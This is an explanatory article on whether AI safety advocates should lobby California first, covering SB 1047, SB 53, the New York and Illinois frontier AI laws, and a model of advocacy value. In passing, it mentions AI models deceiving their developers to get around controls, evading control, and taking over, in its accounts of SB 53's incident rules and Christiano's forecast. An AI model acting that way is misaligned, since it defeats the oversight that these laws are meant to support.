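# The Sacramento-first strategy in AI safety advocacy

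## How California came to regulate frontier AI developers

The Sacramento-first strategy is a descriptive name for the view that non-profits seeking laws against severe harm from advanced AI should start with the California legislature in Sacramento. These organisations have few staff, little money and limited political influence, so they must choose where to press for legal duties on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a computing threshold set by law.

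Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, and a rule made there may shape what they do everywhere. An organisation that puts California first has to win over one legislature and one governor. It could instead work in several states at once, so that no single veto ends the effort, and hope that enough states will pass similar laws for companies and Congress to treat them as the norm. The remaining option is to seek a federal law, which would bind companies in every state and override conflicting state laws. Congress has so far passed no comprehensive statute on AI.

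### What a state may do while Congress does not act

States do not need permission from Congress to regulate AI companies. They have a general power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of the people within their borders, and they routinely use it to regulate employers, insurers and doctors. The Constitution, which among other things restricts states from burdening interstate trade, limits that power, as does existing federal law on the same subject. There is little federal law on frontier model development for a state rule to conflict with.

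Congress could displace California's rules for frontier AI developers with a single act, because federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject, and courts also set aside state rules that conflict with federal ones. How much state law a federal AI statute would displace depends on whether it set a floor or a ceiling. A floor lets states add stricter rules, which is why California can have a higher minimum wage than the federal one. A ceiling forbids stricter rules, as with many medical devices, for which states may not add safety requirements to the federal ones. The difference matters a great deal to safety organisations because a weak federal floor would leave a stronger California law in place, while a weak ceiling could displace it.

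The California effect is the spread of a California rule beyond the state, either because firms find it easier to apply the rule everywhere or because other governments copy it. When the legislature passed its first frontier AI bill in August 2024, the legal blog Inside Global Tech expected it to become a de facto American standard if Congress did not act. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer for one of the groups behind the bill, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that much of the hostility to it had little to do with its details. According to Calvin, opponents feared that other states would follow California, and they wanted to stop the regulation of AI models immediately.

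### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was the author of the bill, SB 1047. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener took up the subject after talking with people in the city who worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Wiener published an intent bill, which stated goals without detailed legal provisions, and looked for organisations to help write the rest.

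He found three sponsors, the Californian term for groups that help to draft and promote a bill while a legislator carries it as its author. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Economic Security California Action is an economic-policy group that wanted public access to computing power as well as safety rules. Encode Justice, now Encode, is a youth-led non-profit that campaigns on AI policy.

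SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with costly modifications of such models. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

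Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the detailed regulations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

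Calvin called all this "remarkably modest". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill did not create a licensing regime or ban models above a given size. But a duty to withhold a product that poses an unreasonable risk is a real constraint on a company, and the industry treated it as one. Calvin said the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was the loudest opponent, while Google and the technology trade associations lobbied more quietly. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, also opposed the bill, citing a critical letter by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stayed neutral and asked for amendments. It judged the bill good on balance after the legislature made many of them, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*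 (2024), a statement by the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

The bill passed the legislature easily. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), it was introduced in February 2024 and passed the Senate in May. The Assembly approved it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next day, 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

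Newsom's reasons for the veto were in tension with one another. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a threshold based on cost and computing power would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also found the bill too strict on large models, because it applied the same standards whether they worked in a high-risk setting or performed "the most basic functions". He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Wiener replied the same day that the message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and that he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the text. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* later attributed the veto to industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. This is the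 losing side's explanation, though Pelosi's public opposition supports part of it.

But Newsom did not dispute the state's authority. He wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

### The expert report

Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts to help the state find workable rules: Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Fei-Fei Li, whose letter Pelosi had cited against SB 1047. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June.

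*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It started from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early on thin evidence may impose useless rules, but waiting for proof may leave it unprepared when capabilities jump. The California report therefore favoured rules that produce evidence. Developers would publish information about their safety practices and tests, outsiders would evaluate the models, the law would protect employees who raised concerns, and a reporting system would collect reports of harms that occurred in practice. The report called this approach "trust but verify". It drew on the history of the tobacco industry, where companies weakened state efforts to protect consumers by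 suppressing research on the harm their products did.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is also relevant to Newsom's demand for empirical grounds because it lists what had changed in the months since the veto, drawing largely on the companies' own publications. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Neither statement proves that a catastrophe was near, but they made it harder to dismiss the risk as a fantasy of the bill's supporters.

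### What SB 53 requires

Wiener turned the report's recommendations into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The legislature narrowed the bill, dropping, among other things, a plan for independent audits from 2030. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on 12 September 2025 and the Senate 29 to 8 the next day, according to the roll calls in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it has been in force since January 2026. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. Newsom hoped for a California effect, writing in his *SB 53 Signing Message* (Office of the Governor of California) of a chance to offer "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders".

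The law applies in two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In October 2025 only a few models, including ones from OpenAI and xAI, had crossed the computing threshold, but Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, expected other major laboratories to follow soon. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change these definitions.

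Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The table lists the duties and who owes them, following the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

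| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report with each new model | Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a means of contact | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
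| Models in internal use | None | Send the state Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the same office within 15 days; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Nothing further |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging of, or retaliation against, staff who handle these risks | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
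| Civil fines | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Nearly all of these requirements concern disclosure. Companies must give the public or the state transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The whistleblower provisions protect employees' jobs so that they can disclose information. No provision sets a level of safety that a model must reach or forbids a release, no matter how dangerous the model proves in the company's own tests.

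The safety framework comes closest to a duty to be safe, because a large developer must comply with the framework it writes and publishes. The statute lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, secures its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and handles risks from internal use, but it lets the company set the standards. A developer would break the law by skipping strict testing it had promised, but could comply easily if it had promised very little.

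SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or injury. The only incident they must report without actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required a report as soon as the theft or escape of weights demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53's higher threshold reduces the burden on companies, as Singer and Phillips-Robins observe, but it may also leave governments with less information for dealing with future harms.

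The whistleblower section covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, but not contractors. California's general law already protects other employees who report violations of statutes, which now include SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek fines. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier.

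Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Who supported SB 53 and who opposed it

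Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047. The third sponsor this time was the Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety legislation. Many safety, labour and children's organisations also supported the bill.

Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only tentative support, endorsed SB 53. In a letter printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the company said that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It welcomed the bill's use of disclosure requirements instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It noted that the bill would make compulsory what Anthropic and several rivals already did, and argued that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety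 work and disclosure. The statute does less to prevent this than the letter implies, because a company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification.

Three business groups that represent technology companies, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. In a joint letter, they called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also worried about trade secrets and saw no need for whistleblower rules specific to one industry. Their most substantial complaint was that the revenue test exempted small developers of powerful models from the larger duties. The governor's own experts supported them on this point, having warned against thresholds based on company size and cited the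 Chinese firm DeepSeek as a small developer of influential models.

Newsom had raised much the same objection to SB 1047, and SB 53 did not address it. The new law kept the computing threshold and added a revenue test, so its main duties applied to even fewer companies. It dropped the 2024 bill's shutdown requirement, audits and ban on unreasonably risky releases, and it removed most of the financial penalty for a violation. These changes probably mattered more than the choice of threshold in Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

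Despite the concessions, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 without conditions. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association later asked Newsom to veto the bill. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, granted that the law contained some thoughtful provisions for startups, but he objected to a state "regulating how the technology is developed" at all. He wanted the federal government to lead on that.

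## The case for putting California first

The argument for starting in Sacramento has five premises: the companies are in California, the legislature is willing to regulate them, few advocates work there, Congress is stalled, and time is short. The first four alone would be a reason to work in California steadily for years. Adding the fifth makes it an argument for moving people there now.

### The companies, the legislature and the advocates

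A state can most easily regulate a company whose offices, records and staff are within its borders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California. Singer and Phillips-Robins called California "one of two jurisdictions with the greatest capacity" to bind frontier developers by law, the other being the federal government. Their claim left room for other states to act, and New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks similar to SB 53.

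The legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53 by large majorities, and California's leaders have since moved further towards regulation. In November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that include mandatory independent testing, a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human input). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom also planned an executive order to help state agencies put new AI rules into effect faster once the legislature passed them. On 7 December lawmakers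 introduced several bills, including AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27, which would limit how fast AI capabilities advance.

Congress looks much less promising. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* described it as seemingly unable to compromise on rules that balance safety and innovation. In *RTFB*, a reading of the two California bills, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that calling for a federal bill to handle the problem was "no longer credible". A year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, for fear that the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively. He still sees that risk, but he now endorses the bill and considers waiting worse, because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that this may be the best opportunity to act.

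The evidence that few advocates work in California is weaker. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, cites an estimate by Nikola Jurkovic, who writes about AI forecasts and strategy, that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation there, or one for every eight members of the legislature. Moses also looked for organisations that focus on extinction-level risks and have people shaping California policy. He found two, Encode and the non-profit Fathom, and asked readers to name others. The list omits the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, so it cannot confirm the figure of 15. Even if the true number were two or three times as high, though, the field would still be very small.

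### Jurkovic's argument from short timelines

Jurkovic made the most urgent version of the case in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (13 November 2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at it. Timelines are forecasts of when either will arrive. Jurkovic's median forecast for superintelligence was perhaps early 2028 if nobody slowed development, and he expected AI to automate and greatly accelerate AI research during 2027.

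Jurkovic's main evidence was an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. According to *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at about twice their historical rate since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Jurkovic also relied on an extrapolation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress, reached the present level of acceleration in about March 2027. Real progress in automating AI research was therefore ahead of a scenario that Jurkovic already considered extremely bullish.

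AI research may accelerate sharply before the leading company has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Jurkovic argued that in a substantial share of such cases, the world can avoid catastrophe only through a pause or aggressive pacing (deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance) within 6 to 12 months. A plan that takes three years to produce results would be nearly useless in those cases, and he thought most non-technical people in AI safety were working on such plans.

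He told them to choose among three approaches. They could persuade the companies to slow down or pause without government involvement. They could lobby California for a law or an executive order requiring the same. Or they could lobby Congress or the Trump administration, but only if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face incident, named after a platform where developers share AI models, occurred within the next six months. Jurkovic's summary does not rank work on the companies against work on California. But since it attaches a condition only to federal lobbying, it implies that California is the only government worth lobbying unless such an incident occurs.

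Technical researchers have a supporting role in this plan. Jurkovic wanted outside groups to measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and the way companies divide their computing power, because nobody can enforce a pause without these measurements. He also wanted assessors inside the companies to investigate incidents and look for hidden capabilities.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano shares Jurkovic's alarm. He predicted that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time*. But the forecast behind the strategy has changed twice. Jurkovic's earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, assumed a median of 2027 for AGI. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029 because his predictions for 2025 had been too bullish. In November he returned it to about the end of 2027, mainly because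 of METR's report on one company. An advocate who had planned around the February estimate would have had much more time to spend on Congress.

### A goal, a template or leverage

People who favour starting with California may want a state law for its own sake, as a template for other governments, or as leverage for a better federal law. These aims call for different bills and imply different predictions.

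For Jurkovic, the California law is the goal itself. It has to be strong and take effect quickly, but no other government needs to follow. If Jurkovic is right, such a law will change how companies train and use their most powerful models, even outside the state. The view would be wrong if companies complied only in California, moved the regulated work elsewhere, or produced the required paperwork and kept developing models at the same speed. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so it is a poor test of this view.

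If California's SB 53 is a template, its main value is in leading other governments to pass similar laws sooner than they would have alone. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, credits it with inspiring the New York and Illinois frameworks and argues that California's experience can supply evidence for federal policy. Singer and Phillips-Robins observe that many states wait for others to set a precedent before they adapt a bill. New York is a doubtful case, since its legislature had already passed its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act, when Newsom signed SB 53. California did not give that bill's supporters the idea, though it may have strengthened their position.

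*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law, while the most pro-regulatory ones had made little progress. Other states may therefore copy a mild California law but not a strict one. The argument that California's laws serve as a template would fail if other states kept declining to copy the parts that matter for catastrophic risk, or if they would have passed the same laws without California.

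Newsom has also used the state's rules as leverage. Newsroom America reports that he called on Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or to treat it as a floor and not a ceiling. A strict state law may give companies a reason to seek a uniform federal one, and it gives Congress a standard to match. If this works, federal proposals should become stronger as California's law does. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years in exchange for independent audits. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, not just whether it followed its own framework, and an aide to Representative Lori Trahan said that companies would have to do whatever the auditors found necessary. This exchange fits the leverage theory, but the bill's contents alone cannot show that pressure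 from California produced the audits.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, expected the reverse. In *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, Omaar (2025) thought that SB 53 would have been imperfect but genuine progress as a federal statute. As a state law, she argued, it fragments the national market and makes a bipartisan compromise in Congress harder. Omaar would be right, and the leverage theory wrong, if Congress overrode California and replaced its law with weaker rules or none.

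The three aims should be kept apart because preemption would affect each differently. If Congress replaced California's law with an equally strong federal one, those who wanted leverage would have succeeded completely, and those who wanted a template would have lost little. Jurkovic might still have lost what he needed if the federal rules took a year to come into force.

### The value of a campaign as a product

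To compare California with another route, an advocate can multiply five quantities:

$$V = p \times s \times c \times q \times d$$

Here *p* is the chance that the law passes, and *q* is the chance that it then survives the courts and Congress. The law's strength, *s*, is the share of catastrophic risk it would remove from the AI development it governs, and *c* is the share of frontier development it governs. The discount for delay, *d*, is 1 if the law takes effect early enough to remove all the risk it could, and 0 if it takes effect too late to remove any. *V* is the expected share of total risk that the campaign would remove.

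Because the quantities are multiplied, one very low value makes the whole product low. A perfect pause law that takes effect after people have lost control of AI systems is worth nothing, even if it passed unanimously. Raising one quantity can also change the others. A stronger bill gives companies more reason to fight it in the legislature, in court and in Congress, so a higher *s* tends to lower *p* and *q*. The veto of SB 1047 is an example.

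Reducing delay involves a similar trade-off. California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, as Moses notes, so a bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, close to Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence. Moses lists four faster routes: an urgency clause, a budget bill, an executive order, or emergency powers. An urgency clause makes a bill take effect at once, which raises *d*, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which lowers *p*.

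Advocates also disagree about *s*, even for the same law. Moses gives high priority to safety standards that a model must meet before release. Raemon, a LessWrong user who commented on the overview, expected such standards to be a minor obstacle at most. On this view, the next few models are not the main danger, and the priority is to slow down training. Someone who agrees would put a high value on SB 27 and a low value on most other AI safety bills.

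### What one more advocate adds

The formula gives the value of a whole campaign, but a person deciding where to work needs to know how much one more advocate would add, which depends on how many are already there. Suppose that each doubling of the number of advocates raises the chance of passage by five percentage points. Going from 15 advocates to 30 would then raise the chance as much as going from 150 to 300, so each newcomer to the smaller group would add about ten times as much.

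The table applies this assumption to California and Congress. Every input is illustrative except the 15 advocates in California, which is Jurkovic's estimate.

| | California | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the law (*s*) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Share of frontier development covered (*c*) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chance of surviving courts and Congress (*q*) | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Value left after delay (*d*) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
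| Share of risk removed if the law passes (*s × c × q × d*) | 10% | 17% |
| Advocates already at work | 15 | 150 |
| Gain in chance of passage from one more | 0.47 points | 0.048 points |
| Expected share of risk removed by one more | 0.047% | 0.008% |

In this example, a federal law is worth much more than a California one, yet an extra advocate does nearly six times as much good in California. The entire advantage comes from California having fewer advocates. If it also had 150, one more would remove only about 0.005 per cent of the risk there, and Congress would be the better place to work. With these inputs, the two are equal when California has about 90 advocates, so the conclusion could hold even if there is a large error in Jurkovic's count.

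The assumption about doubling is much more fragile. A field may have few people because the work does not need many. Mowshowitz reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is co-sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, and that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1. Bills with such backing might pass without a sixteenth advocate. The newcomer could still help resist amendments that weaken a bill or find the last votes for an urgency clause. But someone new to state politics would spend part of a 6 to 12 month campaign learning how the legislature works, and the example does not account for that time.

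### Calls and letters

Some supporters of the strategy are trying to recruit the public. Moses is working on a letter-writing campaign. *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a larger campaign, asking Californians to phone their state representatives in support of the November recommendations. The target is 23,552 calls by 1 May 2027, about 200 for each member of the legislature. Ben AI Safety chose that deadline because they think superintelligence will almost certainly not arrive before then.

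The target comes from a model of messaging campaigns applied to a state of about 40 million people, and the post says that the recommendations are likely to become law if the campaign reaches that target. This is far too confident, because legislators will also hear from companies and trade associations, and a call from a wavering member's district has more effect than one from a safe supporter's. The target is also more precise than any such model can justify.

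The schedule at least makes the plan easy to check. It sets targets of 50 calls by 1 December and 203 by 1 January, and the total has to quadruple again by 1 February. Organisers will know early whether the campaign is growing as planned, but nearly 60 per cent of the calls fall in April, so legislators would feel most of the pressure only in the last few weeks.

### Readers who expect AI to take longer, or less time

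The urgent case for California depends on a fairly narrow range of forecasts, in which there is enough time to pass a state law but not a federal one. If AI progresses faster, even a state law would come too late. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), five state lawmakers who include Scott Wiener, wrote in September that AI advances would probably outpace "the current speed of government action". They still wanted laws, but they urged the companies to set up a safety framework immediately. The group includes lawmakers who wrote two of the main state frontier bills, so its appeal to the companies supports Jurkovic's advice to work on them directly. When 80,000 Hours asked Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, whether legislation could succeed if AGI was only a few years away, she also looked beyond it, distinguishing the "slow grind of bills and hearings" from a broader and more ambitious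 kind of politics.

Many informed people expect slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either figure warranted a serious plan. A 20 per cent chance is enough to justify some urgent work in California. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and someone who shares that estimate has little reason to give up on Congress for lack of time.

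Congress is also starting to pay attention. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 40 current members who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, a number that has doubled about every five and a half months. If that growth continued, more than half of Congress would have discussed these subjects about 15 months after the count, which is too late for Jurkovic's horizon but early for Erdil's. However, discussing a subject takes much less commitment than voting for a law, and the essay finds only about three members at the higher level of commitment it calls Level 3.

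Longer timelines would also leave time to draft a better bill, which removes Mowshowitz's reason for accepting one that the state might implement badly. They weaken the argument from neglect less. If *d* in the worked example rises to 0.95 for California and 0.9 for Congress, an extra advocate still does about four times as much good in California as in Congress. But the staffing gap is unlikely to last ten years, even though it may last one, and with these figures the advantage disappears once California has about 66 advocates.

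## The case for working in several states at once

The best argument for working in several states at once is that one governor can set back an effort that depends on a single state. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, no other state had a comparable law, and frontier developers had no state safety duties of this kind until SB 53 took effect more than a year later, in January 2026. If similar laws exist elsewhere, a veto, a lost lawsuit or a hostile new governor in one state leaves the others' rules in place, and a company that sells its models nationally still has to obey them. No large developer could easily give up California, New York and Illinois, which state lawmakers estimate make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

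Passing laws in several states reduces the risk from courts but not the risk that Congress overrides them all. Suppose courts have a 25 per cent chance of striking down any given state law, and Congress has a 30 per cent chance of overriding all of them. A single law then survives with probability 0.7 × 0.75, or about 53 per cent. With three laws, and courts that decide independently, the chance that at least one survives is 0.7 × (1 − 0.25³), or about 69 per cent. More laws could not raise that chance above 70 per cent, because of the risk from Congress.

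Passing similar laws in several states protects better against political setbacks in one state than against court challenges. California, New York and Illinois are in different federal appeals circuits, so a ruling in one circuit would not bind the others. But an argument that defeated one law would probably work against a near copy, and a Supreme Court decision could settle the matter for all three states.

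### New York passes a strong bill, then rewrites it

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, were the lead sponsors of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The RAISE Act was the stronger of the two. Like SB 1047 but unlike SB 53, it would have barred the release of some models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The initial version also required third-party evaluation. That requirement met fierce opposition, according to CSIS, and was not in the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

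In early 2026 New York overhauled the act to bring it close to SB 53 and removed the ban on releases. The state kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations, a duty to register, and a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois legislators worked from the California and New York texts when drafting SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, also Democrats, led the work. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously on 27 May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

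The Illinois law's main addition is an annual audit, which no other state requires. From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor with access to expertise in frontier model safety. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict this to its premises and forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

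The auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the act, which largely means whether it followed its own safety framework, however weak. There may also be too few auditors. The Center for American Entrepreneurship objected in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) that no infrastructure exists to carry out such audits credibly. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first. The delay until 2028 gives the profession time to grow, but if Jurkovic's forecast is right, the first audits would begin at about the time superintelligence arrives.

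The table compares the three laws, following Latham & Watkins except on whistleblowers in New York, where it follows CSIS.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
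| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Transparency reports | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
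| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general enforces | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general enforces |

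### Independent leadership or copies of California?

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the California, New York and Illinois laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". In this account, California contributed transparency, New York added incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois added the audit. That simplifies the history, since New York moved to the California model only after its legislature had passed a stricter bill of its own.

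California clearly influenced the final text. The three laws use materially identical thresholds and consistent definitions of catastrophic risk. The order of events also suggests that SB 53 made it easier for Hochul to sign. Without it, she would have had to decide on a bill that banned some releases, with no enacted law to align it with. She might have vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, or demanded different cuts.

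Illinois is better evidence of independent leadership. Its legislators copied most of their bill but enacted an audit duty that California had twice failed to enact, first when SB 1047 was vetoed and again when the legislature narrowed SB 53. Working in several states can therefore spread California's law and also give advocates another chance to pass what California rejected. However, matching California can weaken a bill, as it did in New York, where it meant giving up the strongest provision.

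### Bills in Republican-led states

All five lead sponsors of the enacted laws are Democrats, so opponents can easily present frontier AI safety as a liberal-state cause. A law in a Republican-led state would make that much harder. It would also give the state's Republican members of Congress a reason to oppose a federal override, which would cancel their own party's work at home.

The idea has some support on the right. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compared the three laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But frontier bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska all failed in 2026.

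Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, sponsored Utah's HB 286. The bill, published as the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), mostly resembled SB 53 but had stricter rules on reporting incidents. Large developers would have had to report any theft of model weights, and any loss of control that materially raised catastrophic risk, even if nobody had been hurt. SB 53 does not require either report in that case. The bill would also have required child protection plans for widely used chatbots.

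A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February the White House sent state leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and gave no reason beyond its conflict with "the Administration's AI Agenda". Days later the Republican House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

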